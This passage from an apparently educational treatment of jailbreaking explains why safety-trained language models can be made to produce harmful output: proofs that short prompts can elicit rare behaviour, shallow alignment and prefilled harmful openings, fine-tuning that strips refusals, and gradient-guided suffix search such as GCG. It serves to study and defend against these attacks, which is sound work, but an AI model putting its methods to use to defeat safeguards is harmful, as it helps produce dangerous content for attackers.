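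Suppose the odds of the bad component to the good one start at 1 to 999, and each token of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component. Ten tokens multiply the odds by 1,024, which gives the bad component a weight of about 51%. After 15 tokens the weight is 97%. If safety training had made the starting odds a thousand times lower, at about one to a million, the attacker would need 20 tokens instead of ten to reach 51%. The required length grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so making the behaviour rarer helps much less than one might expect.

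Wolf and colleagues make this precise by scoring every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Their main theorem has two conditions besides the mixture. First, the bad component's average score must be at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Second, when the bad component writes a text, each new sentence must add more than a fixed amount $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. If both hold, then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

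$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The proof draws the prompt from the bad component. After $n$ sentences the log of the ratio exceeds $n\beta$ on average, so it must exceed $n\beta$ for at least one text of that length. Using that text as the prompt raises the odds of the bad component by a factor of at least $e^{n\beta}$, which outweighs its small starting weight once $n$ is large enough. The model then behaves almost exactly like the bad component, whose score is at most $\gamma$.

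For two behaviours in the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\ln(1/\alpha) = 20$, $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.4 sentences.

Some common precautions force the attacker to use a longer prompt but don't rule out the attack. If the developer puts well-behaved instructions at the start of the prefix, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the prefix and counts in favour of the good component, so the attacker has to add text to outweigh it. If a program draws $n$ replies and keeps the best behaved, the required length grows by $\ln n / \beta$, which is less than one sentence for 1,000 replies and a $\beta$ of 10.

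Wolf and colleagues say that their prompts also work under greedy decoding, because the entire model converges to the bad component. This also requires the bad component's own greedy output to be bad. The theorem concerns the average score over random draws, while greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and the resulting text may not be typical of those draws. Suppose the bad component begins a refusal with "Sorry" 30% of the time and divides the other 70% evenly among ten compliant first words. Its average score could be well below zero, but greedy decoding would still pick "Sorry".

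### How far the assumptions hold

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so describing the model as a mixture assumes almost nothing. The theorem's substantive assumptions are the two conditions on the bad component, which a model can fail to meet even if it always has some chance of behaving badly.

If a model writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, no prompt can make it misbehave more often. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the model can't contain a component that is bad in every sentence and has a fixed weight $\alpha$ above zero. The probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row is $0.01^n$, which eventually falls below any such $\alpha$. So a small chance of bad behaviour doesn't by itself guarantee that some prompt will bring it out. The abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* makes its claim for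 any behaviour of nonzero probability, but only "within the limits of this framework", and those limits exclude models like this one.

No real language model ignores its context like this, but the example shows that the disagreement is about why models refuse. If a model refuses because the prefix so far resembles text in which an assistant refuses, adding enough text of another kind should change its behaviour. But training may have made the model respond to the harmful content itself, however that content arises, in which case more harmful text might even strengthen the refusal. Real models could do some of each.

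Wolf and colleagues tested this indirectly in the same paper, because nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a trained network. As a substitute for that component, they took a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to be safe, and trained it on statements showing the opposite of a desired trait, such as agreeableness. They then fed sentences generated by the copy to the original and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were. The gap shrank roughly in a straight line over the first three sentences, as the theory predicts, and the original began to produce statements like the copy's. A standard set of safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

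This shows that a few sentences can change the model's output a lot. The result is weaker evidence for the mixture, because a model that merely imitates the style of the preceding text would behave the same way, and GPT-2's repetition loops show that models do extend patterns in their prefix. The tests also concerned attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and declining to voice an attitude may not work the same way as declining to give dangerous instructions.

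Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about a fifth as large in the version of the model without safety training as in the safety-trained version. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also separate it more sharply from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in the prompt has a larger effect. They leave this as a conjecture, and the finding may not hold more widely.

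The guarantee also has practical limits. It covers only the next sentence, not a long harmful answer. It establishes that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues reply that prompts from their substitute worked, so a rough copy of the bad component may be enough for an attacker who can train one.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without splitting the model into good and bad components. Its proof covers all the ways a model could distribute probability over possible answers to a harmful prompt, and bounds the share of these distributions from which an attacker could not reach a harmful answer. The proof assumes that the model's outputs are mostly meaningful explanations. It is also an existence proof, and gives no method for finding the prompt. Because the two proofs have different starting points, the conclusion depends less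 on any single assumption, but neither proof can be used to predict how a particular model will respond to a particular text.

### Which tokens can a short prompt bring to the top?

A more direct approach is to choose a token and search for text that makes it the most likely one. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues did this in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They call a token reachable from a given passage if some short text, placed before the passage, makes greedy decoding pick that token next. This means the added text has to bring the token's margin above zero.

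Researchers tested three open-weight models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on passages from Wikipedia. For each passage and target token, a program searched for added text that would make the target the most likely next token. It tried texts of one token first, then longer ones, up to ten tokens.

The easiest targets were the words that actually came next in Wikipedia, which a model often ranks highly already. The program reached over 97% of these across 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For 25 passages, it also tried each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens and reached at least 85% of them on every model. Finally, Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least. Most of these would make no sense after the passage, but the program still reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b.

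Among the tokens that the program managed to make most likely, the original ranking hardly affected how much text it had to add. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the most likely after an addition of four tokens or fewer. This is a problem for judging a model's safety by the low probability it assigns to a harmful continuation, because the log-loss on one prefix gives little indication of how hard an attacker would have to work to lower it.

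The 46% is a minimum, because a suitable text may exist even when the search fails to find one. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ possible texts of ten tokens, and no program can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Bhargava and colleagues proved that a limited amount of added text can't make a single attention layer produce every output. The layer's output combines contributions from the fixed passage and the added text. If the passage pushes the output far from the target, the added text has to cancel that push, and its greatest possible effect grows only in proportion to its length. Beyond a certain distance, $k$ added tokens are not enough. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of this area, describes successful searches as giving a lower bound on what is reachable and theory as giving an upper bound for attention. A network has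 many layers with other operations between them, so the theorem doesn't prove that any particular token is out of an attacker's reach.

These results don't transfer directly to refusals. The three models had no refusal training, the targets were single tokens, and the added text came before the passage, whereas an attacker usually adds text after a developer's instructions. Steering a whole reply is also much harder than making one unlikely word come next, because even a target opening requires each of its tokens to be the most likely at its step. *GenCtrl* (2026), which extends the approach to dialogues and to models that generate images, reports that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". It counts a model as controllable over a set of outputs only if, from every starting point, some input can bring the model to each output in the set. An attacker needs much less than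 that, because one harmful reply is enough.

### Tokens that can never be the most likely

For a few tokens in some models, no prefix whatsoever can make the margin positive. The reason lies in how the network computes a token's score, $h \cdot x_i$, from its two lists of numbers, $h$ for the prefix and $x_i$ for the token. Suppose the list for one token, $x_0$, is a weighted average of the lists for other tokens, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are positive and add up to 1. Then its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

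$$h \cdot x_0 = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(h \cdot x_i) \le \max_i \, (h \cdot x_i)$$

If a token's list of numbers is an average of other tokens' lists, no prefix can make it score higher than all of them, because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. For example, if three tokens score 3, 1 and −1, a fourth whose list is the simple average of theirs scores 1. Changing the prefix changes all four scores, but the fourth score is still the average of the other three.

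Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) identified this effect in language models in *Stolen Probability*. If we plot each token's list as a point in space, the affected tokens lie inside the convex hull, the shape that the outermost points enclose. In their example, if "America" lay inside the hull, the model could never give it a high probability, even after "the United States of".

They looked for such words in small models of two designs, with lists of 50, 100 and 200 numbers. In one design, their method flagged 6,155 words when the lists had 50 numbers and 2,064 when they had 200. In the other, the count fell from 4,631 to 2,009. Longer lists give the points more directions in which to stick out, so fewer end up inside. The method was approximate and too slow for large models.

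Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test. For each token, their program either finds a list $h$ that gives it the highest score or proves that none exists. They also allowed for a fixed bonus that some models add to each token's score, which the simple argument about averages leaves out. In seven widely used language models, including GPT-2, they found that every token could come first. In 13 of 143 translation models, all from one family of 32 models, they found tokens that never could. Most of these were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found no such tokens.

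Compressing a model can create new cases. Engineers often round a model's numbers to 8 bits to save memory, which can make two tokens' slightly different lists identical. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds that this happens to some tokens in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families if the rounding includes the layer that computes the scores. Deployed systems often avoid the problem by keeping that layer at higher precision. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the affected tokens were also rare in ordinary text. The program that divides text into tokens produced none of them from a sample of Wikipedia articles in 34 languages.

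Developers could not usefully turn this weakness into a defence by arranging the lists so that harmful words never come first, because harmful replies consist mostly of ordinary words. A model that could never write "chop" or "leek" would be useless for many harmless requests, such as those for soup recipes. The tokens that can never come first are too rare and odd to hinder an attacker.

An attacker may still be unable to reach some of the other tokens. The exact test shows that some list $h$ would put each of them first, but the network may never produce that list from any actual text. Grivas and colleagues suspect that some tokens are very hard to produce for this reason. That could explain some of the failures on Falcon-7b, where the search missed 54% of random targets, although a longer text or a better search might have reached some of them.

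## Why does safety training leave models open to a bad opening?

Safety training made the soup model rarely start with a compliant opening, but when it does, the recipe still follows 90% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real chat models have the same weakness, which they call shallow safety alignment. Training changes the first few tokens of the reply just enough to produce a basic refusal.

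Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing the base and aligned versions of two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an aligned model has also had instruction and safety training. Llama-2-7B came out in 2023 and Gemma-7B in early 2024, and both are small and several generations old.

### Refusal words in front of an untrained model

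Qi and colleagues tested base and aligned versions of Llama and Gemma on 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the aligned version to 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

They then started the base models' replies with one of five short refusal phrases. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Longer phrases worked better. For example, extending a bare apology by a few words cut Llama's share from 14.4% to 2.1%.

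These base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a writer who starts by refusing a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making refusal words likely at the start of a reply. The aligned models' replies fit this explanation. Llama began with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with a single phrase in 96.7%. To find out whether safety training actually works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions token by token.

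### Per-token KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the divergence at the answer's $k$-th token is

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It is large if the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

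Suppose a simplified soup model can begin its reply only with "Sorry" or "Chop". The base version gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and the aligned version gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence at the first token is

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.90} = 2.24 - 0.08 = 2.16$$

Now suppose the answer begins with "Chop", and the next token can be only "the" or "two". The base version gives these 0.80 and 0.20, and the aligned version gives them 0.78 and 0.22. The divergence at the second token is

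$$0.78 \ln\frac{0.78}{0.80} + 0.22 \ln\frac{0.22}{0.20} = 0.001$$

At the second step, both versions have "Chop" in their prefix, although the aligned one would almost never have written it. Fixing the text this way shows what an aligned model would do in the middle of an answer it normally refuses to begin.

Qi and colleagues collected these harmful answers by giving each of the 330 instructions to a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the two models predict nearly the same next tokens, so the aligned model has learned little about stopping partway through.

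If so, an aligned model should continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Qi and colleagues started the aligned models' replies with the first tokens of harmful answers and sampled the rest. As they inserted more tokens, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also examines how easily further training removes the refusals. The aligned Llama was trained on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tested after every few updates. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the answers had the highest log-loss and produced the largest updates, and the model's predictions for them changed most. This fits the diagnosis that safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, because a few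 updates acting mostly on the opening would probably do less damage if the model had also learned to refuse later on.

### Why training can settle there

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models encounter during training. When developers train on example refusals, the examples come from people, who don't naturally write a reply that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. When developers reward good replies instead, they score replies the model wrote itself. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model receives almost no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues call the result a local optimum in the model's parameters.

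Suppose training penalises every recipe in the soup model. The model begins compliantly with probability $q$. After a compliant opening, it continues to the recipe with probability $p = 0.9$ and otherwise turns back. If a refusal never leads to a recipe, the expected penalty is $qp$. The training signal on each choice is the rate at which this penalty changes with the score of the unwanted option. This rate is $q(1-q)p$ for the opening and $qp(1-p)$ for the later choice.

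| Probability of a compliant opening | Signal on the opening | Signal on the later choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

At the start of training, the signal on the opening is four times as strong as the signal on the later choice of whether to give the recipe, so the model learns mainly to refuse at once. As compliant openings become rare, the signal on the later choice falls to a six-hundredth of its original strength. By then the model has nearly stopped learning to refuse after a compliant opening, where it would still give the recipe nine times out of ten.

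Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version of this argument. Young assumes that a fixed function gives every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training reduces the average score while penalising KL divergence from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a reply given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of the $t$-th token to the training signal is then

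$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that would raise the token's log-probability fastest. The covariance measures whether the tokens that such changes favour also lead to more harm. If every possible token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is exactly zero and that position gives no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which this is always the case. Beyond it, more data or longer training can't create a signal if the objective stays the same.

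The signal on the later choice is exactly zero only if the first few tokens completely determine how harmful the reply will be, which is a strong assumption. A softmax never gives any token a probability of zero, so a real model always has some chance of turning back from a bad opening. If a judge reads the whole reply and counts one that turned back as harmless, the opening alone can't determine the harm. In the table, the signal is small but never zero.

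Young also proves an approximate result that fits real models better. Let $I_t$ be the average squared change in expected harm when the $t$-th token appears. The training signal at that position is at most proportional to the square root of $I_t$. The values of $I_t$ add up to the total variance in harm, so each one measures how much its position contributes. In the soup model with a 0.98 chance of refusing, the opening accounts for about 90% of the variance in whether a recipe appears, and the rest of the reply for about 10%. If safety training is weak and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence at each position after training is at most proportional to $I_t$. That would produce a curve like the one Qi and colleagues measured, high at the start and low afterwards.

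Real networks use the same parameters at every position, so training the opening also changes the probabilities of later tokens. Young finds that the aligned model can then differ from the base model beyond the harm horizon, but in ways unrelated to harm. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the harm is already settled by that point. Researchers can test the resulting prediction that, late in a harmful answer, an aligned model may have different probabilities from its base version but should be no more likely to return to a refusal. The proofs also treat one prompt and one reply at a time and assume the harm function is known, whereas in practice developers use a learned reward model that can score replies incorrectly.

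*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a refusal becomes easy to predict once it has begun. When training minimises a token's log-loss, it pushes up the token's score with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A first word such as "Sorry" with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01.

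If the base model gives every token after some point a probability close to 1, safety training provably leaves the probabilities from that point on close to the base model's. The proof covers both direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, and training on example refusals. It assumes a fixed number of small updates and limits on how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

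Lyu and colleagues checked the main assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, but then stayed around 0.5 instead of near 1. They call this a softer version of their assumption, but it weakens the argument considerably, because training still pushes a token at 0.5 about half as hard as it pushes "Sorry", and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens.

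A simpler explanation is enough for training on example refusals. Every later token in these examples follows a refusal, so however strongly training adjusts those tokens, it never shows the model what to write after a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues' argument is more useful for preference pairs, whose rejected replies do contain harmful text. Training lowers the probability of that text but barely changes the tokens that are nearly certain given the earlier ones. The formula for direct preference optimisation also implies that the training updates shrink once the model prefers the refusal by a wide margin, and the first few tokens alone can provide that margin.

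### Fluent continuation against safety

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed a different explanation in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023). Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. A refusal straight after an eager, helpful opening would read oddly, so what the model has learned about plausible text favours the harmful answer. In their view, this preference outweighs safety training, whereas Qi and colleagues argue that safety training hardly affected the later tokens.

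Both accounts rely on a base model continuing text coherently, which is also why the base Llama and Gemma models looked safe when their replies began with refusal words. The accounts imply different remedies, though. If the problem is missing training, then training on examples where the refusal comes later in the reply should largely solve it. If the objectives conflict, the model has to learn to write less coherent text whenever a reply has gone wrong, and a larger model won't be safer just because it is better at continuing text.

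Another difference is that a pull towards fluent continuation should operate wherever harmful text appears, even in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in an ordinary refusal and letting the model continue. They used a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that they had trained further on plain refusals. The refusal text before the harmful piece gave almost no protection. The model gave harmful replies in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the length of the piece, compared with 75% to 84% when the same pieces came at the start of the reply.

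This rules out the idea that a model is safe once it has begun to refuse. It is consistent with shallow alignment, because we would also expect a model whose later probabilities match the base model's to continue the harmful text.

Training a model at one position and attacking it at another separates the accounts better. When Lyu and colleagues taught a model to recover from bad openings, it resisted them much better, but the training protected it less well against harmful text in the middle of a refusal. The improvement supports Qi and colleagues' view that missing training is part of the problem. The weaker protection mid-refusal suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to the start of a reply, and that it still tended to continue harmful text elsewhere.

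Wei and colleagues' account also includes a conflict between safety and following instructions, but the evidence for that part is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B rarely followed an instruction to begin its reply compliantly, but it often continued from a compliant phrase already placed at the start of its reply.

### Does the pattern hold on later models?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the KL measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, released by Meta in 2024. On harmful requests from HEx-PHI, the divergence between the aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later in the reply. The curve slopes downward like those for Llama 2 and Gemma.

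But a divergence of 0.5 is large enough to allow for a strong tendency to break off a harmful answer. Suppose training raised the probability of a refusal word from 1% to 20% at some point in the answer and scaled down all the other tokens equally. The divergence there would be only 0.43, yet a model with a 20% chance of breaking off at every token would do so within ten tokens 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 could therefore have such a tendency late in an answer, but the curve alone can't show whether it does.

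Two other results from Bach and colleagues fit Young's prediction that later tokens can change without making the model more likely to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave harmful replies in 47.5% of cases after an inserted opening of only a few tokens. They also listed the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so much of the difference between the two models at later tokens may reflect a change in style.

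However, the aligned model may have some tendency to recover from a bad opening, though that tendency is normally too weak to change the reply. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, which enlarged the differences between the base and aligned models at every step. Harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on tests of general ability changed by only a point or two. If the differences after the opening had nothing to do with safety, enlarging them shouldn't have had this effect. The inserted openings were short, so the tendency to recover might exist only in the first part of the reply.

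The comparison may also mix two model releases. Bach and colleagues describe the token analysis as comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the aligned model, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, but elsewhere they name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the comparison does mix releases, some of the divergence is unrelated to safety training. As a more direct test, Young suggests measuring the probability of refusal words at each position as well as the KL divergence.

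Bach and colleagues argue that the curve falls because early tokens influence everything after them and so get stronger training signals, while later tokens depend on a longer context that dilutes the signal. This explanation is less precise than the proofs by Young and by Lyu and colleagues. Every token has its own term in the log-loss during training, so a longer context doesn't have to weaken the signal.

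### An assessment before the reply

If the first tokens have so much influence, developers could use them for something better than stock refusal phrases. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model to begin each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm. The model then writes a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before answering the user. In one version of the training, the reward depends on whether the decision is right for the conversation and whether an answer follows it.

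Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. Training with a reward for correct decisions raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. The models also wrongly refused more harmless requests, with the rate on the XSTest benchmark rising from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

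Ma and colleagues looked for where the training had acted by measuring per-token KL divergence between the trained model and the same chat model given only the instructions to assess and decide. Both had already been through ordinary safety training, unlike the base models that Qi and colleagues used, so the divergence reflects only the additional training. It was spread over the positions before the decision, peaked near it and then faded. Ma and colleagues conclude that the training works through the assessment and decision instead of through a few refusal words.

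The measurement gives only limited support for this conclusion because it computes the divergence on replies that the original chat model wrote without the new instructions. These replies start answering immediately and contain no assessment or decision. The position of the decision comes from other replies. The curve therefore shows a peak at about the point where a decision would normally appear, but not how the two models differ while writing an assessment.

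Their experiments on the model's decision to refuse or comply are more convincing. In 104 test conversations, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with fixed text and let it write only the answer. When the fixed text ended in a decision to refuse, the models without the new training always answered safely, much as refusal words had made Qi and colleagues' base models look safe. When it ended in a decision to comply, the safety of those models fell sharply, but the models with the new training remained far safer. The new training must therefore have changed how the models answer as well as which decision they write.

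Ma and colleagues also trained versions of Llama without either the assessment or the decision. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety only a little and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Leaving out the decision reduced safety on every test, and on attacks written by people it left the model less safe than the original chat model. Assessing a request before answering seems to help much less if the model doesn't also commit to a decision.

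This matters for reasoning models, which may consider whether to help before they begin the answer. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 with its own reasoning switched on but measured KL divergence with it off, so their curve can't show whether reasoning moves the effect of safety training away from the first words of the answer.

Finally, Ma and colleagues tested how long a decision to refuse protects the rest of the reply. They inserted the start of a harmful answer after a fixed refusal decision and let the model continue. In the models without the new training, a handful of inserted tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama resisted short insertions well but became less resistant as they got longer, while the trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues designed the defence for attackers who can write only the user's messages, and they state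 that it doesn't hold against an attacker who can write an unlimited amount of the reply.

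## How are such texts searched for, and why does the search often fail?

Inserting an opening needs no search, but an attacker who can write only the user's messages has to find a text that makes the model write the opening itself. Most automated attacks treat this as a minimisation problem. Given a request $x$ and a target opening $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the attacker looks for the added text $s$ that gives the opening the lowest log-loss:

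$$\min_s L(s), \qquad L(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss on the soup model's compliant opening starts at 6.91 after a plain request for leek soup, and the attacker wants wording that brings it close to zero.

The attacker wants a harmful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) formalise this goal as maximising the total probability of all replies that a judge would count as harmful. Nobody can compute that total, because there are far too many such replies. The attacker could compute the probability of one complete answer instead, but that answer would be a poor target. As Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, many other answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a text found for one answer would be specific to one request.

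Using an opening as the target is a compromise. The opening's probability is the total probability of all replies that begin with it, and a program can compute it by running the network once. This works if a harmful answer usually follows the opening, as it does 90% of the time in the soup model. A target that is too short works badly because, as Zou and colleagues note, a text telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless would also make an agreeable first word likely.

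### Why small changes can fail

Training can adjust a model's parameters by tiny amounts, but a program searching for such a text can only replace one token with another. The effect of one replacement can also depend on another. For example, if an attacker has added two words to the request for leek soup, whether changing the first word helps can depend on whether the second changes too.

| Added text | Probability of the compliant opening | Log-loss |
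| --- | --- | --- |
| The current two words | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| First word changed | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| Second word changed | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Both words changed | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A program that changes one word at a time and accepts only improvements stops at the first row, a local optimum, although a much better text is two changes away. Trying every pair of changes would find that text, but with ten added tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 112 billion pairs, compared with about 500,000 single changes.

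Another approach is to ignore the restriction at first. The program freely adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the added tokens, as if they were parameters, and then rounds each list to the nearest real token. The rounded text often lacks the effect of the unrounded numbers, a problem that Wen and colleagues called the projection gap in 2023. They designed a method that rounds at every step. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that this method performed poorly for jailbreaks, and in Zou and colleagues' tests it never produced an exact target.

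The search is much easier when the attacker can adjust an image instead of choosing tokens. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports that two text-based searches made Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, produce toxic words in at most 8% of attempts. In its tests on models that also accept images, small changes to the pixels succeeded every time. An image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than a short text does, so the freedom to make small changes may not explain the whole difference.

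The low rate on text could mean either that the model was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, the same paper ran the searches on tests known to have a solution. For each test, a program tried huge numbers of short texts until it found one that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token. The two searches then had to find that text or another that worked. They succeeded in 11.1% and 3.1% of the tests, and in 30.6% and 9.5% when they could use ten times as many tokens. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no text can trigger harmful output.

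### Gradient-guided search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues made automated search much more effective with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This method uses the gradient of the loss to guess which single-token replacements might lower the loss, measures the actual loss for some of them, and keeps the best. "Greedy" here refers to how the method searches for a prompt and is unrelated to greedy decoding.

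In one test, the model had to reproduce a harmful string exactly. GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings on Vicuna-7B and 57 of 100 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25 and 3 for the best earlier method. In another test, Zou and colleagues searched for a single text that would work with 25 harmful requests. On 100 new requests, the text they found had a success rate of 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

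Oddly, in their tests on Llama 2, a single text meant for 25 requests worked for 88% of them, while texts found by searching separately for each request worked only 56% of the time. Every separate search could have found the shared text, so either those searches stopped well short of the best text, or a lower loss didn't reliably mean more success. Later work supports both explanations.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) used random changes instead of gradients to search for such texts on Gemma-7B, and found signs that the search stopped before reaching the best ones. With a fixed number of attempts, the average loss got worse once the added text passed a certain length, even though extra tokens give an attacker more texts to choose from and should therefore improve the best achievable loss.

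Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried to help the search escape local optima by letting it sometimes accept a slightly worse text. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate didn't change by more than the margin of error when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

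With ordinary GCG and the GPT-4o judge, Tan and colleagues measured success rates of 62.6%, 39.9% and 4.0% on models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models are harder to search. But the three models come from three different companies, and the largest also writes out reasoning before it answers, so size is only one possible cause of the lower rates. Success also depends on the search algorithm. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed ones that outperformed more than thirty existing algorithms.

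### A low loss that still ends in a refusal

The loss is a sum over all the tokens in the target, while greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. An added text with a lower loss can therefore be worse at making the model produce the target.

| | Target one | Target two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.40, best rival 0.30 | 0.30, refusal 0.65 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.40, best rival 0.30 | 0.99, best rival at most 0.01 |
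| Total log-loss | 9.16 | 1.29 |
| Probability of the whole opening | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Greedy decoding produces | the target opening | a refusal |

An attacker who compares total losses would keep the second text and discard the first, but only the first works under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding reproduces target one because each of its tokens leads the closest rival by a margin of 0.29. For target two, the margin at the first step is −0.77, so greedy decoding produces a refusal from that step. The result depends on the smallest margin, which can't be read from the total loss.

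If the total loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, the opening has a probability above one half, and greedy decoding always produces it. Above that value, the loss alone doesn't determine whether greedy decoding will produce the opening. For example, a single-token target with a probability of 0.49 has a loss of only 0.71, but greedy decoding will choose a rival token with a probability of 0.51 instead.

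The threshold is easy to misread when researchers quote the average loss per token. For a ten-token opening, the guarantee applies only if the average is below 0.069, and the limit is lower still for longer openings. Target two's average of 0.13 is above that limit, even though it looks very low.

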